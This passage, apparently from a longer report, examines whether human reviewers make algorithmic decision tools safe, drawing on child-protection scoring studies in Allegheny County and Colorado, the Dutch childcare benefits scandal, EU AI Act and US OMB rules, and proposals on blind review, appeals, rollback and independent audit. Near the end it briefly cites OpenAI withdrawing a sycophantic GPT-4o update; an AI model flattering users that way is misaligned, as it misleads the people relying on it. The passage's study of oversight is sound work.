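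Adding a human reviewer can even leave people with less legal protection. Some rights under Europe's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency may avoid having to honor them by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

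Overruling the model more often wouldn't solve the problem either. In the Colombian experiment described earlier, the police officers who most needed the algorithm's advice were the ones who overrode it.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Most of the evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect or abuse, which means sending an investigator. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report as a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

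For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score workers saw with the score the tool should have shown across 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

The workers partly followed the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label under the tool's own standard, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

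The workers also caught many of the scoring errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. They were responding to real differences between families, since investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited in this range and for 15% of the rest.

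Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that carried it. Some of the families in the mislabeled reports may have needed a visit anyway, since a lower score doesn't mean that a child is safe.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Its benchmark is the score that a working tool would have shown, so it demonstrates that workers could recover information the tool had lost, but not that they were better than a working tool. They could do so because the fault affected only the tool, and the county's records, which they could open themselves, were still correct. If the records had been wrong too, the workers would have had only the call to go on.

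### What the workers did to racial disparities

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) simulated what would have happened in the same county if the tool had decided alone.

| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
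| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The difference in screen-in rates between Black and white children was less than half as large for workers who used the tool as it would have been for the tool alone. This is partly because the tool alone would have screened in more children of both races, but its disparity was also larger in relative terms. It would have screened in Black children at 1.36 times the rate of white children, compared with 1.16 times for the workers.

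The first row shows that the gap was about the same with the tool as without it. The workers kept the tool from widening the disparity, but using it did little to reduce the disparity already present in their own decisions.

It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate. In an earlier version of the analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the claim that either was better. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here because the county's decision whether to investigate affects whether a child enters foster care.

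### A trial that used hospital records

A more recent experiment avoids that problem by measuring harm with hospital records, which the agency doesn't produce. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with 4,681 observations in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions.

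Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when their family's score was available to the teams. The overall rate of investigation didn't change, so the gain came from choosing different families, though not simply from investigating more of the high scorers. The teams' written notes suggest that the score saved them time searching through a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed since.

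The trial also suggests that the tool didn't worsen disparities. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but none of these changes was statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 4% of the children were Black. Workers with access to the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable rise in harm.

This is the strongest evidence in the area that a model and its reviewers can do better together. But it tests whether adding a model helps experienced staff, while the usual policy question is whether adding staff makes a model safe. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate how it would have performed. They found that the teams would probably have done better than the algorithm on both harm and fairness. That estimate needs more assumptions than the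 21%, which comes directly from random assignment.

The favourable results in both counties came from workers who had information the model lacked and were free to disagree with it. Allegheny's workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered, but they couldn't vary it in their study. In Colorado the tool improved fairness more in larger teams, but the county didn't assign people to teams at random. These conditions are all plausible explanations, but nobody has yet separated their effects by experiment in either county. A public agency can easily fail to provide any of them.

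### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning model to detect errors and fraud in applications for childcare benefit. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) recounts that the model used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to people who weren't Dutch citizens. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some fell into poverty, some couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children.

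Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the model, which the authority had trained on past applications marked correct or incorrect. An official had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand but was given no reason for a high score, and so couldn't know whether a missing invoice or the applicant's nationality had raised it. A reviewer without that information can search the whole file for something wrong or accept the score, and either choice tends to confirm it.

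Such a model also learns from confirmed suspicions. If officials examine non-citizens' files more often and more closely, they will record more mistakes there, and those records will make the next version more likely to send such files back for review. The discrimination didn't depend on this loop, however, because a model trained once on the same data and never updated would still have used nationality.

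The penalty came from how the tax authority and the courts read the benefits law, not from the model. For years they treated the benefit as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire year's benefit. The authority also pursued whole groups of parents at once. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The authority had started that investigation because of suspicions about the agency, not because of the model's scores.

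An example helps separate the two causes. Suppose each family has received €10,000 and has a €500 gap in its paperwork. Fair selection would catch 20 of these families, and skewed selection catches 30.

| Total that families must repay | Fair selection (20 families) | Skewed selection (30 families) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the disputed €500 each | €10,000 | €15,000 |
| The whole €10,000 each | €200,000 | €300,000 |

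The effects of the two causes multiply. With these numbers, fixing the model perfectly would still leave families owing €200,000. Fixing the law alone would cut the total to €15,000 but leave the discrimination in place. The real proportions were surely different, but the law and how officials and judges applied it made the repayments harsh, while the model helped determine who faced them.

Correction took years and came from outside the team that ran the system. After the Ombudsman's report in 2017, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the issue. The Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. That December a parliamentary committee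 published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

The model had been in use for about six years when the court changed its position. A caseworker who understood exactly what was wrong could have spared a few families a false accusation, but had no power to change the model or the law.

### What European law requires

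Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, high-risk uses include systems that help decide who gets a job, a school place or certain essential public services.

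Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the agency to measure how often its reviewers defer to the system, so an office whose reviewers agree with the system 88% of the time could comply on paper without learning that most of this agreement is deference.

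Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Lawmakers explained in Recital 155 that this monitoring is key to dealing with systems that keep learning. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement agencies, so the developer of a predictive policing system may lack the patrol data it needs to detect a feedback loop.

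Most of these duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 15, for uses such as benefits, education and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| All duties, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

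A system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. A city could therefore install a benefits model in November 2027 and retrain it on the results of its own decisions for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applied to it. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would apply throughout.

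The Omnibus delayed the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 15 but not the one that contains Article 72, so the monitoring duty has applied in principle since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, lists the duty as in force since then for AI in certain regulated products. But it has probably had little practical effect so far, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk were also delayed and older systems have an exemption. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan the monitoring.

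The technical standards are late too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The Omnibus already makes it easier for agencies to look for feedback loops. It allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Agencies that do this must apply strict safeguards, but the Omnibus doesn't require them to look for loops.

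Even when Article 15 applies, its wording will leave room for argument. Deman sees a gap in how the Act handles bias that emerges only during use. It is also unclear whether a model that engineers refit once a year "continues to learn" under Article 15. Under the definitions in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the law in an online archive, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the original assessment didn't foresee it. A provider that announces annual retraining at the start might therefore avoid a new assessment each time. A hospital model whose predictions of death come true because doctors withdraw treatment may also not look biased, since its outputs match the records.

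### What United States rules require

The US has no equivalent general law. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people access to a timely human review and appeal.

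The memorandum gave agencies a year to document that their systems met these requirements and required them to stop using any that didn't, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. It has no equivalent of Article 15's duty on feedback loops. It also doesn't bind cities, counties or states, which run most of the country's policing, schooling and child protection, so it doesn't cover Allegheny County's tool.

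*Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) describes the memorandum as part of a wider shift since 2024, in which the US, the EU and China have all loosened their approach to favour innovation. The delays in the Omnibus, which came later, fit that description.

They also note that a right of appeal is not enough by itself, because people can't contest a model's role in a decision if they don't know it had one. In the Netherlands, only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies reported appeared in the public register. France's family benefits agency at first refused to release the code of its scoring model, saying that doing so would "give fraudsters the keys".

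### Decisions made before seeing the score

Neither legal system specifies how an agency should keep its reviewers independent of the model. The simplest way to test their independence is to pick some cases at random and have reviewers decide them before seeing the model's score or recommendation.

In the benefits office, reviewers who decide 200 such cases would agree with the model in about 120. That gives an estimate of $q$ of 60%, give or take 7 points, which is plainly different from the recorded 88%. The office can then work out how often its reviewers defer:

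$$d = \frac{A-q}{1-q} = \frac{0.88-0.60}{1-0.60} = 0.70$$

At 15 minutes a case, this takes 50 hours of work. The formula assumes that reviewers who see the score but still examine the case agree with the score as often as reviewers who never saw it. If the score sways them, the formula also counts that influence as deference, which is a minor flaw for this purpose.

The closest experimental support in the earlier sections comes from a language model, which approved far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before judging another's. For people, the case for deciding blind rests here on the arithmetic. A blind decision shows only that the reviewer was independent, and reviewers may share the prejudice that the decision model learned from their predecessors. The agency still needs outcomes from a holdout or a random audit to find out who was right.

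### Reasons and time

Neither the Dutch officials nor Allegheny's workers were given reasons for the scores they saw, but Allegheny's workers caught many of the errors because they could open the family's records and had the experience to read them. Access to the underlying evidence may therefore matter more than an explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation could have helped or hurt. Workers who saw the tool's inputs might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and never looked at the original records.

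As staff leave, an agency loses people who have experience deciding cases without the tool. If a fifth of them leave each year, only about a third remain after five years. The agency can replace that experience by having new staff decide cases without seeing the score for their first few months, which also provides a steady supply of blind decisions.

Reviewers need enough time to check each case properly. Suppose five reviewers each have seven working hours a day and the model flags 400 cases a day. They have just over five minutes per case. If a proper check takes half an hour, they can do only 70, so if the office requires them to sign off all 400, most of the sign-offs will not reflect a proper check. The office would learn more if they checked 70 cases properly, some chosen at random and some because the consequences are severe, and marked the other 330 as unreviewed. Retraining could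 then exclude the unreviewed decisions or give them less weight, instead of counting them as agreement with the model. The law may still require a person to look at every case before a benefit stops, in which case the office has to flag fewer cases or hire more people.

### Appeals that correct the data

An appeal usually corrects only one decision. A claimant who wins gets the money, but the original refusal may stay in the training data labeled as correct. An agency therefore needs a rule that every successful appeal changes the training label as well as the payment.

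Appeals reach only a few of the errors. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins. The office corrects those 20 labels, but 180 wrong ones remain among the other 980. If it re-examined 100 of those at random, it would expect to find about 18 more mistakes. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence of good decisions. When an appeal succeeds, the office should also search for other cases with the same fault, since the people in them may not know that they could win.

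Judging a model by how few successful appeals it produces would be worse than ignoring appeals. If 20% of wrongly refused claimants appeal successfully in one district and 2% in another, a model can reduce successful appeals from 20 to 2 by moving 100 wrongful refusals from the first district to the second. The number of errors stays the same, but they now affect people who are less likely to appeal.

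In the Dutch case, parents did appeal, but for years judges applied the same all-or-nothing reading of the law as the tax authority. A label upheld on appeal would have looked especially reliable. Appeals can correct training data only if the body that hears them is willing to question the rule behind the decision, as the Council of State did in 2019.

### Stopping and rolling back

Someone must be able to switch the system off, and the agency must be able to carry on without it. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update quickly because an earlier version was ready to take its place. To be able to do the same, a benefits office has to keep the previous model, a manual procedure and enough staff who can follow the procedure.

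After an office restores an older model, records from the faulty version's period remain in its training data. If the faulty version ran for the last six months and the office trains on five years of records, a tenth of them come from that period, assuming a steady caseload. If it trains only on the latest year, half do. Each record should therefore include the model version in use, the score it gave and whether a reviewer saw that score. The office can then remove or recheck the affected records before it retrains. Outside researchers were able to study the fault in Allegheny County's tool only because the county could recalculate what the tool should have shown.

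It helps to decide in advance when to suspend a model. The benefits office might suspend its model if blind agreement falls below 70%, or if a random recheck finds that more than one refusal in ten was wrong. Without such a rule, officials who see a recorded agreement of 88% and a backlog of cases may leave the model running. Suspending a model that improves decisions can also harm people, so a suspension should trigger an investigation with a deadline.

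### Who should own the review

A team whose budget or reputation depends on the model's results has reasons to accept figures that make the model look good. The people who choose the blind cases, hear the appeals and decide whether to suspend the model should therefore report to a separate body, such as an audit office, an ombudsman or a court. In the Netherlands, such bodies forced a correction, although one of the courts had first helped to prolong the harm.

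Evaluations are often only partly independent of a tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado tool, also co-leads the research programme that includes Grimon and Mills's trial. This would have been a serious weakness if the trial had measured success by the tool's own records. But Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance, assigned families at random and counted hospital admissions, so the developers had little scope to influence the result.

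Outside reviewers can also make mistakes when they work alone. Stapleton and colleagues first used data in which one child could appear under several identification numbers, and Allegheny County's staff told them about the problem. An independent reviewer should let the team that runs the system check the data, but should publish the conclusions whether or not the team likes them.
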